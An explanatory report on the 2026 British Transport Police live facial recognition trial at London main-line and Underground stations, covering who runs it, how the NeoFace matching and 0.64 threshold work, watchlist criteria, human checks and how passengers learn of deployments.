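# The 2026 trial of live facial recognition on the London Underground

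## What is being trialled on the Underground, and who runs it?

On 11 August 2026 British Transport Police (BTP), which polices the London Underground and the railways of England, Scotland and Wales, began using live facial recognition (LFR) at Victoria Underground station. LFR software compares passengers' faces in a live video feed with images of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers to possible matches. BTP had been trialling it at London's main-line stations since February. Victoria was the first deployment at a station of Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the Underground, and it went ahead on the planned day, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

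In police usage, a deployment is one authorised LFR operation at one place for a limited time. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets out the routine. Staff put up signs and a bright yellow mast that carries the cameras. The cameras cover a marked area, the zone of recognition, where they can capture faces clearly enough to compare them. As people walk through, the software checks each usable face against the watchlist, the set of images that BTP has compiled for that deployment. If the software finds two faces similar enough, staff see both pictures, and an officer decides whether to speak to the person. When the deployment ends, BTP cancels the authorisation.

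British Transport Police puts its LFR cameras on the station concourse. Other forces use vans parked at the roadside, which may be how Londoners know LFR, but British Transport Police says in its published FAQ that vans do not suit the layout of a station.

### BTP's operation, TfL's stations

The day before the Victoria deployment, Transport for London (2026) fairly described itself as "supporting" the trial. British Transport Police (BTP) runs the operation with its own trained staff and picks the stations using intelligence and crime data. In its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026), an assessment of the project's privacy risks, BTP takes responsibility for the watchlist, and its staff draw the names from the force's own crime-recording system. Only the technology comes from outside. The Japanese company NEC makes the software, NeoFace, and Bedroq, a reseller of NEC's hardware,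 supplies the camera units.

TfL is providing access to its stations, talking with interested groups, and commissioning independent research into how safe people feel at the start and end of the programme. Siwan Hayward, TfL's director of security, policing and enforcement, said that TfL would monitor the effect of LFR over the following four months. There is no sign that TfL staff see the alerts or hold the list. On the form, BTP left the box for sharing data with outside parties unticked. But the form dates from 10 February 2026, half a year before TfL became involved, and TfL was still directing readers to that version in August.

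British Transport Police's B Division, whose area includes London, runs the trial, and Chief Superintendent Chris Casey is the senior officer responsible. Each deployment needs written authority from an officer of at least superintendent rank, who must first judge whether it is lawful, necessary and proportionate. In an emergency an inspector can give the authority, and a superintendent then reviews it. There are three levels of command, which British police call gold, silver and bronze. Gold sets the strategy, silver has tactical charge and can halt the operation, and bronze directs the officers on the spot. The force's policy lets the gold commander also act as the authorising officer, so one superintendent can both authorise a deployment and command it. An officer of chief-officer rank must be told about every deployment beforehand, but the policy does not require their approval.

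In *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, British Transport Police credited the move to months of work with TfL, the Rail Delivery Group (which represents the train companies), the Department for Transport and the Mayor's Office. At the main-line launch in February, Casey thanked the Department for Transport, the Rail Delivery Group and Network Rail, the public body that owns the tracks and runs the largest main-line stations. Neither announcement mentions a role for these partners in the operation itself. Kaya Comer-Schwartz, London's deputy mayor for policing and crime, welcomed the trial and promised to follow its results "with interest", which suggests she is observing it rather than helping to run it.

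TfL's own reason for taking part is to tackle sexual harassment and violence towards women and girls. It presents LFR as one of several tools for doing so, and cites research that the agency 2CV carried out for it in May 2024. Of 150 girls aged 13 to 16, 116 said they had experienced unwanted sexual behaviour on a journey involving public transport in the previous year. Of 1,006 respondents to another question, 400 had chosen not to make a journey by public transport because they felt unsafe. Asked what would help, women and girls brought up LFR as a way to identify offenders and alert the police. The research doesn't establish that LFR would prevent the behaviour. LFR can only find people who are already on a watchlist, and much of the behaviour involves men whom no police force is yet looking for.

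### From London Bridge to Victoria

BTP announced the trial in November 2025 as a six-month pilot at large London stations, with cameras due within weeks. Biometric Update's *British Transport Police to trial live facial recognition on railway stations* placed the news next to the mass stabbing of 1 November on a London-bound train in Cambridgeshire, which put eleven people in hospital. The attack did come before the announcement, but that is weak evidence that it prompted the pilot. BTP has said that it did a good deal of research and planning beforehand, and it gave December 2025 as the intended start in its impact assessment, which would have been very fast for a project conceived in November.

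BTP missed the December date. It submitted the assessment to its data protection staff on 10 February 2026 and switched the cameras on at London Bridge railway station the following afternoon (ADS Group, *British Transport Police launch LFR tech trial*, 2026). This was one day before the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, was due to close a ten-week public consultation on how to regulate the technology, an overlap that Computer Weekly pointed out.

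British Transport Police (BTP) carried out 18 deployments between February and July, according to *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026). The stations included King's Cross and Liverpool Street, and BTP's web page on the trial listed Euston for 11 June. The names can be confusing because London Bridge, Euston, King's Cross, Liverpool Street and Victoria are all main-line stations that share their names with Underground stations next to or beneath them. All the deployments before August took place on the main-line side.

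The original six months ended on 11 August, the day of the Victoria deployment. The day before, BTP had announced that the trial would continue to November and rotate between Underground and Network Rail stations, so the Underground deployments were in addition to the main-line ones. TfL and Carter both give the extension as four months, which matches BTP's end date if August and November are both counted. BTP extended the trial even though the first six months had produced only one alert, which was wrong. Carter's remark that the trial "ended with no arrests" refers to that first phase, as the same article also reports the extension.

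Neither the August announcements nor the press reports identify a station after Victoria. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reported on 18 August that the cameras would move between stations until November, without saying which. At the end of September, Carter still wrote of the technology "moving into the London Underground" and named no station there. BTP had undertaken to publish the date and place of every operation in advance, so its deployment record is the place to look for the later stations. It is unclear whether BTP stopped the trial in November, extended it again or began to plan for permanent use, as no announcement of any of these has surfaced.

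### Not the only facial recognition, and not the only AI, in London's stations

An ordinary CCTV camera records a scene, and a person has to recognise anyone in it, either live or from the footage afterwards. LFR automates that recognition. The software turns every face it captures into a biometric template, a numerical description of the face, and compares it with the templates of people on the watchlist while the passenger is still walking through. Passengers who are not on the watchlist therefore have their faces measured too. The LFR cameras also record ordinary video. In its impact assessment, BTP presents LFR as an addition to its planned operations, officers on the spot and existing station cameras.

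Police forces also use retrospective facial recognition, which starts with an existing picture. After a robbery, for example, a detective might take a still from the CCTV and search for the face among stored police images to learn who it is. With LFR, the police generally already know who the person is and want to find them. BTP's policy for the trial does not cover retrospective searches or any covert use of facial recognition.

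It also leaves out handheld facial recognition, which police call officer-initiated or operator-initiated. An officer photographs one particular person and runs a search on the spot, without scanning other passers-by. British Transport Police (BTP) states on its trial page that it keeps its needs under review but "does not presently use Operator Initiated Facial Recognition". On 26 February 2026, the website of London's main force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), had the same sentence apart from the force's name. That day the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, published a release about a handheld trial that the Mayor had just disclosed. This suggests reading BTP's sentence only as a description of the present, though it does not suggest that BTP is secretly using handheld checks.

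The Met's LFR operations are a separate programme with separate commanders, and they take place on the streets. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* sets out plans to put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after a pilot in Croydon. These cameras would stay in one place for a while, but the Met intends to move them as crime patterns change. A passenger could in principle leave a BTP zone at a station and walk into a Met zone on the street outside, where a different watchlist is in use.

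Some of the early coverage confused the BTP trial with an earlier test of AI on station CCTV. That system wrongly flagged children as possible fare evaders when they walked closely behind their parents at stations including Willesden Green. City AM's article describes these errors correctly, but it appeared around the time of the February launch under the headline *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. Anyone who read only the headline would conclude that BTP's system had picked out children as suspects.

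TfL ran that earlier test at Willesden Green for a different purpose. Detecting fare evasion involves analysing how people move, whereas LFR checks whether two pictures show the same face. A fare-evasion system can mistake a child who follows a parent too closely for a fare evader. This shows that AI on station cameras can misfire in unexpected ways, but it isn't evidence of how often LFR will confuse one face with another at London Bridge or Victoria.

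### What BTP said it wanted to find out

On its trial page, BTP says the purpose of the trial is to assess the effectiveness of LFR on the railways, its impact on public safety and the public's response to it. In its answers to common questions, BTP keeps the first two aims but replaces the third with assessing the suitability of LFR for "potential future use" within the force. The second version makes it clearer that the trial is meant to inform a decision about whether to keep the technology. BTP has promised a full assessment once the pilot is complete.

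It is reasonable to test LFR in stations because results from the street may not apply there. BTP notes in its policy that crowding can make the software miss people on the watchlist, raise more false alerts and take longer to process each face. Tube stations are extremely crowded at rush hour. Casey described the Underground phase as a chance to assess LFR "in a different transport environment".

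The effect on public safety will be much harder to establish with this design. BTP sends LFR to places where it expects offenders, and its policy is to use LFR only alongside existing operations, so the cameras arrive with extra police. If crime then falls, the officers alone may be the cause. BTP seems to accept this, because in its statement to Jaffer it reported a reduction in crime during the deployments and attributed it to the wider policing activity and the greater number of officers present. To isolate the effect of LFR, BTP would need comparable days with the same officers and no LFR, but its public descriptions of the trial mention no such comparison.

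## How does the system get from a passing face to a police stop?

Most passengers who walk through the zone of recognition during a BTP deployment at a station never set off an alert.

### The equipment she walks past

The cameras on the yellow mast can pan, tilt and zoom. The server sits in a locked compartment in the mast. The full kit weighs more than 200 kg, according to British Transport Police's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026). The operator monitors the system on a laptop, working from a secured vehicle or a private office where possible, and otherwise behind a screen on the concourse. Engagement officers receive the alerts on handheld devices.

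British Transport Police keeps the system and its watchlist off its main computer network. Staff copy the watchlist to an encrypted USB stick on police premises, carry it to the station and load it there once the system has passed its tests. This isolation makes the list harder to steal, but the list does not update automatically. If officers elsewhere arrest a wanted man during the deployment, someone at the station must remove his picture by hand, with the Bronze commander's approval.

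An algorithm called M40, part of NEC's NeoFace software, does the matching. Surrey Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment Report* records a national agreement to use NeoFace in police LFR vans, as the Met and South Wales Police already do. BTP's masts therefore run software from the same family as those vans. The version matters because one algorithm cannot use a template made by another, and a score of 0.64 may not mean the same in both. Mansfield (2023) tested M40 for the Met and South Wales Police in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. BTP names M40 on its trial page, but its equality assessment says it uses "NEC Neoface V4". These may be two names for one product. BTP should confirm whether they are, since it relies on the M40 test to justify its settings.

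### From a picture to a list of numbers

BTP rates its cameras at 30 frames a second, so if the woman spends three seconds in the zone, she could appear in about 90 still pictures. The software first has to find the faces in each picture by distinguishing the general pattern of a face from coats, suitcases and advertising posters. It does not try to identify anyone at this stage.

Next, the software checks whether the picture is good enough to compare with the list, based on its size, sharpness, angle and lighting. If she looks down at her phone all the way across the zone, the cameras may not capture a usable frame, in which case the software never makes the comparison.

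If a frame is good enough, the software computes her biometric template, which British Transport Police (BTP) describes as analysing "key facial features". Some early systems did this roughly by measuring parts of the face, such as the nose. BTP's documents do not describe how M40 works internally, but face-recognition software of its generation generally uses a neural network, and the features it picks out rarely correspond to anything with a name.

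A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The picture goes in as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The first layer multiplies neighbouring numbers by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of shade, and later ones to larger arrangements such as the area around an eye. The last layer produces the template, a list of fixed length, often several hundred numbers.

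The network's ability to match faces comes from its weights, which are set during training. Developers feed the network a huge collection of photographs in which each person appears several times. Whenever two pictures of the same person produce lists that are far apart, or pictures of different people produce lists that are close together, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the network produces similar lists for pictures of the same face, even if that face was not in the training collection. BTP can therefore load a new watchlist for each deployment without retraining the network. The software runs each watchlist picture through the same network to get its template.

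To compare two templates, it helps to think of each list as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction belong to faces that the network treats as similar. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two templates, $n$ is the number of entries in each, and the denominator divides by the lengths of the arrows so that only their direction affects the score. For example, if a passenger's template were just three numbers, (0.6, 0, 0.8), comparing it with a watchlist template of (0.8, 0, 0.6) would give a sum of 0.48 + 0 + 0.48, or 0.96. Comparing it with (0, 0.8, 0.6) would give only 0.48. All three arrows have length 1, so the division doesn't change these results. NeoFace may use a different formula or rescale the result, but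 it still turns two templates into one similarity score.

The software repeats the comparison for every template on the watchlist, which typically has several hundred to a few thousand entries. If the list had 2,000 images and 10,000 passengers walked past (again invented figures), comparing each passenger with each image just once would take 20 million comparisons. Each comparison carries a small chance that two strangers will look alike, which is one reason BTP tells its staff to keep the list as short as the operation allows.

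### What the threshold changes

POST, Parliament's office for science and technology, explains that police set the threshold between 0 and 1 and that the system ignores any lower score. BTP set its threshold at 0.64, slightly above the 0.6 that some other police systems use, to reduce false alerts.

Suppose the watchlist holds pictures of only three people, A, B and C. The passenger scores 0.41 against A, 0.59 against B and 0.66 against C. These scores are invented.

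| Threshold | Alerts | If the passenger really is C | If she is not on the list at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | B and C | One correct alert and one false | Two false alerts |
| 0.64 | C | One correct alert | One false alert |
| 0.70 | None | The system misses her | No alert, which is correct |

The scores are the same in every row. Moving the threshold changes which resemblances officers are alerted to, but it does not make the software better at telling faces apart. With the same pictures and algorithm, a higher threshold can spare some innocent passengers an alert, but it can also let some wanted people through. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better pictures or a better algorithm.

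The score measures only how similar two pictures are. British Transport Police's published FAQ calls 0.64 a "confidence threshold", and a reader could reasonably conclude that a score of 0.64 means a 64% chance that the match is correct. But that chance also depends on who is walking through the station. If C is on holiday in Spain, every alert for C at Victoria is false, even one with a score of 0.9.

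### Cameras, light and crowds

Everything described so far depends on a decent picture of the face, which is hard to get on a busy concourse. British Transport Police says in its policy that facial recognition usually requires 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and leaves the exact figure to the vendor. It adds that a typical 2-megapixel camera can cover at most three or four people side by side.

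An adult's pupils are a little over 6 centimetres apart, and a 2-megapixel picture is usually 1,920 pixels wide. If the camera frames a strip of concourse 2.4 metres across, enough for about four people, there are 8 pixels to each centimetre and about 50 between the eyes. If the operator zooms out to cover 6 metres, there are only about 20 between the eyes, the very bottom of the range. A wider view takes in more passengers but captures each face in less detail. The zone of recognition is therefore usually smaller than the camera's view, so a passenger can be plainly visible on the video but outside the zone.

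The camera should also capture the face nearly straight on, as in a passport photograph. Mounting it higher on the mast gives it a view over more heads, but also makes it look down on each face more steeply. BTP accepts in its equality assessment that the steeper angle could cause the system to misidentify wheelchair users, people on mobility scooters and people whose height is affected by a medical condition. It responds by visiting the site before each deployment. Its description of the visit is mostly about whether these passengers can get around the zone, and mentions no test of how well the system matches them. The independent study covered only age, ethnicity and gender.

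Light should fall evenly on the face. Strong sunlight from one side is a problem, and staff have to allow for the sun moving during the day. BTP requires cameras that can handle bright and dark areas in the same picture unless the lighting is well controlled. Glare, dim light, a head covering, a cigarette or a sandwich can each spoil a match.

People in a crowd hide each other's faces from the camera. The woman may be in the zone for three seconds and have a taller man's shoulder in front of her the whole time. Crowds also give the computer more faces to find and process, which takes a lot of computing power. The system has a setting for how many faces it will analyse in each frame. If staff set this too high for the hardware, the software falls behind and may skip frames to catch up. Those frames may include the only clear view of someone on the watchlist. If staff set it too low, some faces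 in a packed frame will presumably go unexamined.

Staff can try to narrow the flow of people so that fewer walk abreast. This helps, but BTP warns that restricting the flow too much makes passengers bunch up and block the camera's view of those behind.

Passengers keep walking during any delay, so even a correct alert may be of little use if it comes too late. BTP uses "recognition time" for the average time between a face appearing in the zone and the alert, and the human checks add to that. At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, a passenger covers 14 metres in ten seconds. They may still be in sight on a large main-line concourse, but in a Tube station they could be through the ticket barriers or round the corner of a passage.

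The Underground makes most of this harder. Passengers come off each train in a burst, so even a station with relatively few passengers an hour can have a packed concourse for a minute at a time. Ceilings are often low and passages narrow, which limits where a mast can go. The ticket barriers seem ideal for a camera because people pass through them one at a time, facing forwards. But at a meeting with TfL in June, trade unions objected to the scanning of station staff, and BTP undertook to keep the zones away from barrier lines where reasonable and practical. The concession is sensible, since staff would otherwise pass the cameras all day, but it rules out many of the best positions for matching.

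The Underground may be easier only in its lighting. A ticket hall below street level has steady artificial light and no low winter sun. The trial could measure whether that makes up for the crowding, provided BTP records the conditions at each deployment along with the alerts.

### From an alert to a conversation

If the woman's score against C is above the threshold, the operator and the engagement officers receive an alert with the camera picture and the watchlist picture. The operator, whom the supplier has trained and BTP has signed off as competent, looks at both pictures and considers whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a false match. An engagement officer then makes the final decision on whether to approach her.

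BTP promises two levels of human checking before any engagement, but its policy is less firm. In one passage, the operator assesses the alert and then works with the engagement officer, but in the step-by-step procedure, the operator "or" the engagement officer reviews it. A busy team could read the procedure as permission to do one check instead of two.

Even when both checks take place, they may not be independent. Both people see the same pair of pictures, and an officer who knows that the trained operator has accepted the match has some reason to go along with it. The pictures are also unusually hard to judge, because the software only shows people pairs of faces that it has scored as similar. When it is wrong, the stranger will often look a good deal like the person on the list.

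The operator may be in a van or a back office, but the engagement officer on the concourse can see the passenger's height and approximate age, and can hear her speak. On its trial page, British Transport Police describes an officer comparing the camera image with the person in front of them. This confirms that the officer has picked the right passenger out of the crowd. To judge whether she is C, the officer also has to compare her with the watchlist picture.

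Oddly, British Transport Police's documents disagree about how much these officers need to know. The policy requires them to understand the system, how it performs and what can affect it. The first stage of the force's data protection assessment, which has the same date, describes them as "not trained on the system" but fully briefed by their commanders. A briefing could cover the main points, such as what a score means and why a poor camera angle matters. But the person who makes the final decision appears to have less training than the person advising them, which would be easy enough to fix.

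Face-recognition systems outside BTP also need human judgement. In written evidence published by the UK Parliament, a group of face-recognition researchers argued that the software used in legal and forensic work does not "recognise" faces, because human operators make the final decision about identity. They were writing about database searches that return a list of candidates for a person to choose from. With LFR, the officer more often has to decide whether a single candidate is a match while the passenger is walking away.

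Human checks can also fail to stop a false match from leading to a detention. Biometric Update's *UK police begins live facial recognition trials at railway stations* reports that police detained Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, after the Met's system produced a false match. This single case is little evidence of how often such failures happen.

If the checks and a quick risk assessment support the match, BTP generally expects its officers to approach the passenger. The risk assessment covers matters such as whether she may be carrying a weapon. Officers may be in uniform or plain clothes, but must identify themselves as police at the start. BTP also promises that they will explain why they chose to speak to the passenger and give her a leaflet with contact details.

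At this point, unless a specific power applies, the officer can only ask her questions, as British police can ask anyone under the common law. Under BTP's policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention. It also does not count as formal identification under Code D, the official code of practice on how police identify suspects. The officer has to establish who she is by other lawful means, such as asking her name and checking it against police records.

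If the officer finds that she is C, whom BTP wants to question about a robbery, the officer can consider arresting her under section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. This requires reasonable grounds to suspect her of an offence and to believe that an arrest is necessary. For someone under a court order, the officer might only check that she is complying with its conditions.

Refusing to answer an officer's questions or give a name is not a crime in itself, and BTP reminds its officers that it does not automatically justify an arrest. But if a passenger will not cooperate and the officer genuinely believes it is necessary to act before the checks are complete, the policy allows the officer to use their powers and finish checking as soon as possible afterwards. This exception is understandable if the match is to a violent offender who is about to board a train. It also means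 that an innocent passenger who uses her right to say nothing could be detained until the officer has sorted out the mistake. How often that happens will depend on how strictly officers apply the ordinary legal tests.

Afterwards the engagement officer tells the operator what happened, and the operator logs it. BTP calls a match a false alert if the operator dismisses it from the pictures alone, and a "confirmed false alert" if the officer speaks to the woman and finds that she is someone else. Staff are also supposed to take the picture of anyone they have spoken to off the list by hand. The second stage of BTP's data protection assessment says that this prevents another unnecessary engagement. But if the woman is not C, removing C's picture would seem to mean that the system can no longer flag the real C, while keeping it means that the woman may set off another alert on her way home.

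### Who can halt a deployment

Gold appoints the command team, but Silver and Bronze matter most once the cameras are running. Silver must be at least an inspector, and Bronze normally has to be at the station. Bronze reviews the operation at intervals set by Gold, repeating the authorising officer's legal tests and checking how well the system is performing. An operator who thinks the system is not working properly tells Bronze, who tells Silver if necessary.

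The February policy names Silver as the commander who can halt a deployment, but British Transport Police's equality assessment of August gives that authority to both Bronze and Silver. It also lets Bronze decide whether to stop if a protest breaks out unexpectedly at the station. The August version is more practical, because Bronze is the one who can see that the concourse has filled up or that the sun has come round onto the cameras. But BTP has not published a matching change to the policy, which still tells a Bronze commander who wants to switch the cameras off to take the problem to Silver.

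## Who can be put on the watchlist?

British Transport Police (BTP) has a policy that sets out who it may put on a watchlist. It needs these rules because the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that South Wales Police had left too much of the choice to individual officers. The policy covers people wanted on a court warrant and suspects BTP wants to question. It also covers people on bail or under certain court orders, even if they are complying with every condition and no officer is looking for them.

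### Serious offences, and some that are not

Whether a suspect qualifies for the watchlist depends first on how British Transport Police (BTP) grades the offence. An index in the policy's appendices lists the grades. BTP published the appendices in February in the same file as its first equality assessment, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

| Category | BTP's name for it | Examples | Who qualifies |
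|---|---|---|---|
| A | Serious offences | Murder, rape, robbery, threats to kill, stalking, upskirting | Anyone wanted for the offence |
| B | Victim-based offences | Sexual assault without penetration on someone aged 13 or over, carrying a knife, burglary, bicycle theft, shoplifting over £200, graffiti, drug possession | Anyone wanted for the offence |
| C | Most other offences | Shoplifting under £200, fare evasion, begging, dropping litter | Only people whose offence involved domestic violence or violence against women and girls |

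The name of category B is misleading, since the category also includes possessing khat and selling football tickets without authority. Under the policy's main list of criteria, British Transport Police (BTP) could put a man on the watchlist because it wants to question him about graffiti. Yet BTP says in its FAQ that the pilot is "not intended for the identification of low-level or minor infractions". Transport for London went further in August, saying the trial focused "solely on people sought in connection with serious offences".

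Another passage in the policy may exclude a man wanted for graffiti. For an ordinary deployment at a crime hotspot, the policy requires a serious crime or a "priority" crime type. BTP's annual strategy names its priority offences, and if the policy means those, graffiti may well not qualify. But the index labels all of category B "Priority", which would make him eligible. In practice, BTP may list mainly robbers and sex offenders. Outsiders can't easily check, because the policy commits BTP to publishing how many people were on each list but not what they were wanted for.

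BTP seems to have written the index for another job, probably deciding which crimes to investigate. Its grades appear under the heading "crime screening level", and category A includes a code for rape reports where there is credible evidence that no rape took place. Possessing cocaine is in category C, but possessing crack or "other" class A drugs is in B. BTP also gives the wrong totals, listing 119 offence types in category A and 173 in C, when the index has more than 170 lines for A and only about 90 for C. These problems matter little for a murder suspect, but they could decide whether someone near the boundary goes on the watchlist.

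British Transport Police's equality assessment of 6 August, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), allows BTP to put people on the watchlist for any offence marked as violence against women and girls, "regardless the seriousness of the offence or warrant grading". The February version had the same sentence, so the rule was not widened for the Underground. A reasonable argument for it is that a man who repeatedly harasses women on trains may be wanted only for a low-graded public order offence, yet he is the sort of offender TfL hopes the trial will catch. It would be more honest to tell passengers that the rule is an exception to the focus on serious crime.

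### Bail and court orders

British Transport Police can list a person on bail only if their offence meets the same grading test. At least one bail condition must also either let the police check on the person without suspecting a breach, or be breached simply by their being at the station. A ban from Victoria station would be enough, but a requirement to sleep at a certain address presumably would not. The person should also live or offend in the police division where the deployment takes place, though the policy is unclear on whether this applies in every case.

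The same tests apply to people under any of the eight kinds of court order or police notice that the policy lists. The best known is the sexual harm prevention order, which a court can impose on a convicted sex offender to restrict, for example, travel or contact with children. The others include criminal behaviour orders and stalking protection orders. Some do not require a conviction, and one, the domestic abuse protection notice, comes from a senior police officer rather than a court. In the first stage of its data protection assessment, British Transport Police names only four of the eight, leaving out those for stalking and domestic abuse.

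Listing people under court orders is not unreasonable. If a court has banned a man from a station, the police have few other ways of noticing that he keeps going there. BTP openly announced that it was also looking for people who may be breaching bail conditions or court orders, Police Professional reported.

### Events and infrastructure

The policy has wider rules for what British Transport Police (BTP) calls protective security operations, which protect critical national infrastructure or a public event where intelligence points to a likely threat to public safety. For these, BTP can list anyone with a conviction or caution under the Terrorism Acts of 2000 and 2006 or the National Security Act 2023, among other laws. BTP does not need a warrant or any current suspicion, and the policy sets no time limit. Offences under the Terrorism Act 2000 range down to displaying an article in support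 of a banned organisation, so someone could be listed for one old conviction for that.

BTP's policy gives the example of a technology fair threatened by people who object to its data-privacy practices. The watchlist would include people who have tried to force their way into similar events or have threatened those attending. This is an odd example for a railway force, since the fair would presumably not be held in a station. It also shows that BTP could create watchlists for purposes very different from catching robbers at Victoria.

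### How BTP makes a list

British Transport Police (BTP) may create the watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment. BTP says staff select the criteria by hand, and a script then pulls matching people from Niche, the force's crime-recording system. Each entry includes the person's picture, name, date of birth, any warning markers and the reason they are wanted. If a deployment lasts more than a day, staff must reload the list each day. Keeping the list recent reduces the risk that officers will stop someone their colleagues have already arrested.

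The head of intelligence or a deputy must approve the list before British Transport Police (BTP) can use it. The Gold commander also signs it off, after looking at its make-up by sex, race and age. BTP expects more men than women on its lists, and points out that men made up 78% of the people the criminal justice system dealt with in 2023. The February equality assessment let Bronze commanders cancel an operation if the list was out of proportion to the "operational environment". The August version gives that power to Silver commanders. It is unclear what a commander would compare the list with, since BTP accepts in its authorisation form that a station's passengers may be very different from the people who live nearby.

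The pictures are normally custody images, which the police take after an arrest. A custody image doesn't mean that the person was convicted, or even charged. In its FAQ, BTP says it will use only custody images it holds itself. But if it has none of a person, the data protection assessment allows it to take one from the Police National Database, which pools records from different forces. Staff must first check that the police hold that image lawfully, and leave the person off the list if they aren't confident that they do.

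The one exception is for emergencies, when Gold can add a CCTV picture of a suspect to prevent serious harm, even if the police do not know the suspect's name. Gold must record why this is necessary and whether the picture is good enough, because a poor one may produce more false alerts. British Transport Police (BTP) defines an emergency by referring to its rules for urgent deployments, which cover imminent threats to life but also an "investigative opportunity with limited time to act". Read literally, that could include a suspect who threatens nobody, though the rest of BTP's paragraph suggests it means something narrower. Although the exception is for CCTV pictures, the form for these additions has boxes for pictures from social media and from members of the public.

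In December 2025, independent advisory groups raised concerns about the exception that allows unknown suspects on the watchlist. British Transport Police replied that it was seeking legal advice on whether the exception was lawful and its safeguards sufficient. The force was still giving the same reply in August, although the exception was already in the policy.

### How long the lists are

BTP has committed to publishing the size of each watchlist with the results of the deployment. Its policy and assessments give only a typical range, from several hundred to a few thousand.

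A BTP list of 2,000 would be small by London standards. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records watchlists of 16,834 to 16,846 entries, about eight times as long, for four deployments in four boroughs on 6 and 8 January. The totals are so close that the Met probably used much the same list each time. A closer comparison may be Holyhead, a ferry port in north Wales, where operators used lists of 1,942 and 4,867 in November 2025, according to *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026).

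Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026) reported a complaint from Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, that nearly every watchlist is larger than the one before. BTP had only just begun its deployments, so she can't have been criticising BTP's own lists, but her complaint is a good reason to want figures for each one. A short list also limits how many people the cameras can find.

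### Why would a wanted person be at this station?

British Transport Police is supposed to list people who might turn up at the deployment. It gives four grounds for expecting someone: a last known address nearby, offending nearby, specific intelligence, and "the transient nature of criminal mobility on the railways". The last ground means only that criminals travel by train, which is true of every station and gives an officer no information about the particular person.

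The other grounds can also be applied broadly. An offence may count even if it took place a long way from the suspect's home. The authorising officer can also approve people without any intelligence about where they are, by giving weight to the seriousness of the offence or to the station being a crime hotspot. One of the policy's examples is a man suspected of a serious sexual assault at a London station, whose last known address is in Croydon. BTP says it could list him at its deployments in B Division. It would be reasonable to look for him, but the test would do little to limit where BTP could do so.

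British Transport Police gives different standards for how likely it must be that a person will pass through the station before they can be put on the watchlist. One part of its policy requires "some possibility or likelihood" that they will, and another requires "realistic prospects" of finding them. The data protection assessment requires a "reasonable prospect". "Some possibility" is a very low bar, because almost anyone living in or near London might pass through Victoria at some point.

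Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a wanted man uses Victoria once every 30 days, at no particular time. If the station is open for 18 hours a day and the cameras run for six, the chance that he comes through while they are on is

$$\frac{1}{30} \times \frac{6}{18} = \frac{1}{90}$$

For this one man, that is hardly a realistic prospect. But if BTP lists 900 people like him, it can expect about ten of them to come through the station, though not necessarily through the zone. A list can therefore be useful even when any one person on it is unlikely to come. I think this is the best defence of BTP's loose test, but it justifies only the list as a whole, and the policy requires BTP to justify the inclusion of individuals.

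### Children, disabled people and people changing gender

The age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales is 10, so the police can hold custody images of children as young as that. In February, BTP's rules allowed children of any age on the watchlist if Gold agreed after a risk assessment, and also required legal advice for those under 13. The August version still requires a risk assessment and Gold's agreement for children aged 13 to 17, but bars under-13s for the rest of the pilot. Liberty Investigates' *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12* indicates that other forces have included children under 13.

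British Transport Police (BTP) says it bars children from the watchlist because it cannot readily get the legal advice in time. If that delay is the only obstacle, BTP could lift the bar by getting advice faster. Its own papers contain better reasons for the bar: children's faces change quickly, young children are harder to tell apart, and shorter people are easily hidden in a crowd.

The February appendices require the same legal advice for adults with a disability that may affect the matching, such as a facial injury or the results of surgery, and for adults who have undergone gender reassignment, whose picture on file may date from before it. In both cases BTP must also take technical advice, look for a current picture of good quality and get Gold's approval. The August assessment does not bar either group, although the legal advice would presumably take just as long. These safeguards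 depend on BTP knowing about the disability or the reassignment.

### Missing people and other forces' suspects

BTP left missing people off its watchlists when the trial began and had still not added them by August. Many have never been arrested, so there is no custody image of them, and BTP was not confident of finding a reliable source of other pictures. It also told TfL's disability advisory group in June that missing-person cases do not belong to BTP, which makes sharing the data harder. But it calls adding them a "future ambition", and BTP's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment Stage 2* (2026) already discusses the separate legal basis on which the force could handle their data.

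People wanted only by other forces are also excluded from the watchlist. British Transport Police (BTP) limits the list in its FAQ to people of interest to BTP, and says any change would depend on national policy. The August documents do not add people wanted only by other forces, and TfL was still referring to a "BTP watchlist" the day before the Victoria deployment. However, the August equality assessment lists finding wanted people from outside the force's area and better collaboration between forces as benefits of LFR.

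## Can a passenger avoid the scan, and what is kept?

Passengers are free to walk around the recognition zone, and no officer can make them go through it. But they can avoid it only if they find out about the cameras before reaching them and the station has another route they can manage. Even then, they may appear in the ordinary video from the mast, which BTP keeps for a month.

### How passengers find out

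British Transport Police (BTP) gives advance notice of deployments on its website and on social media, sometimes with very little detail. For Euston in June, it listed only the date and the station name. In its August equality assessment, BTP promises online maps of the places where passengers can avoid the cameras, which it calls "areas of non-compliance". It published its news release about Victoria at 14:01 on 10 August, the day before the deployment, though it may have put the date on its website earlier.

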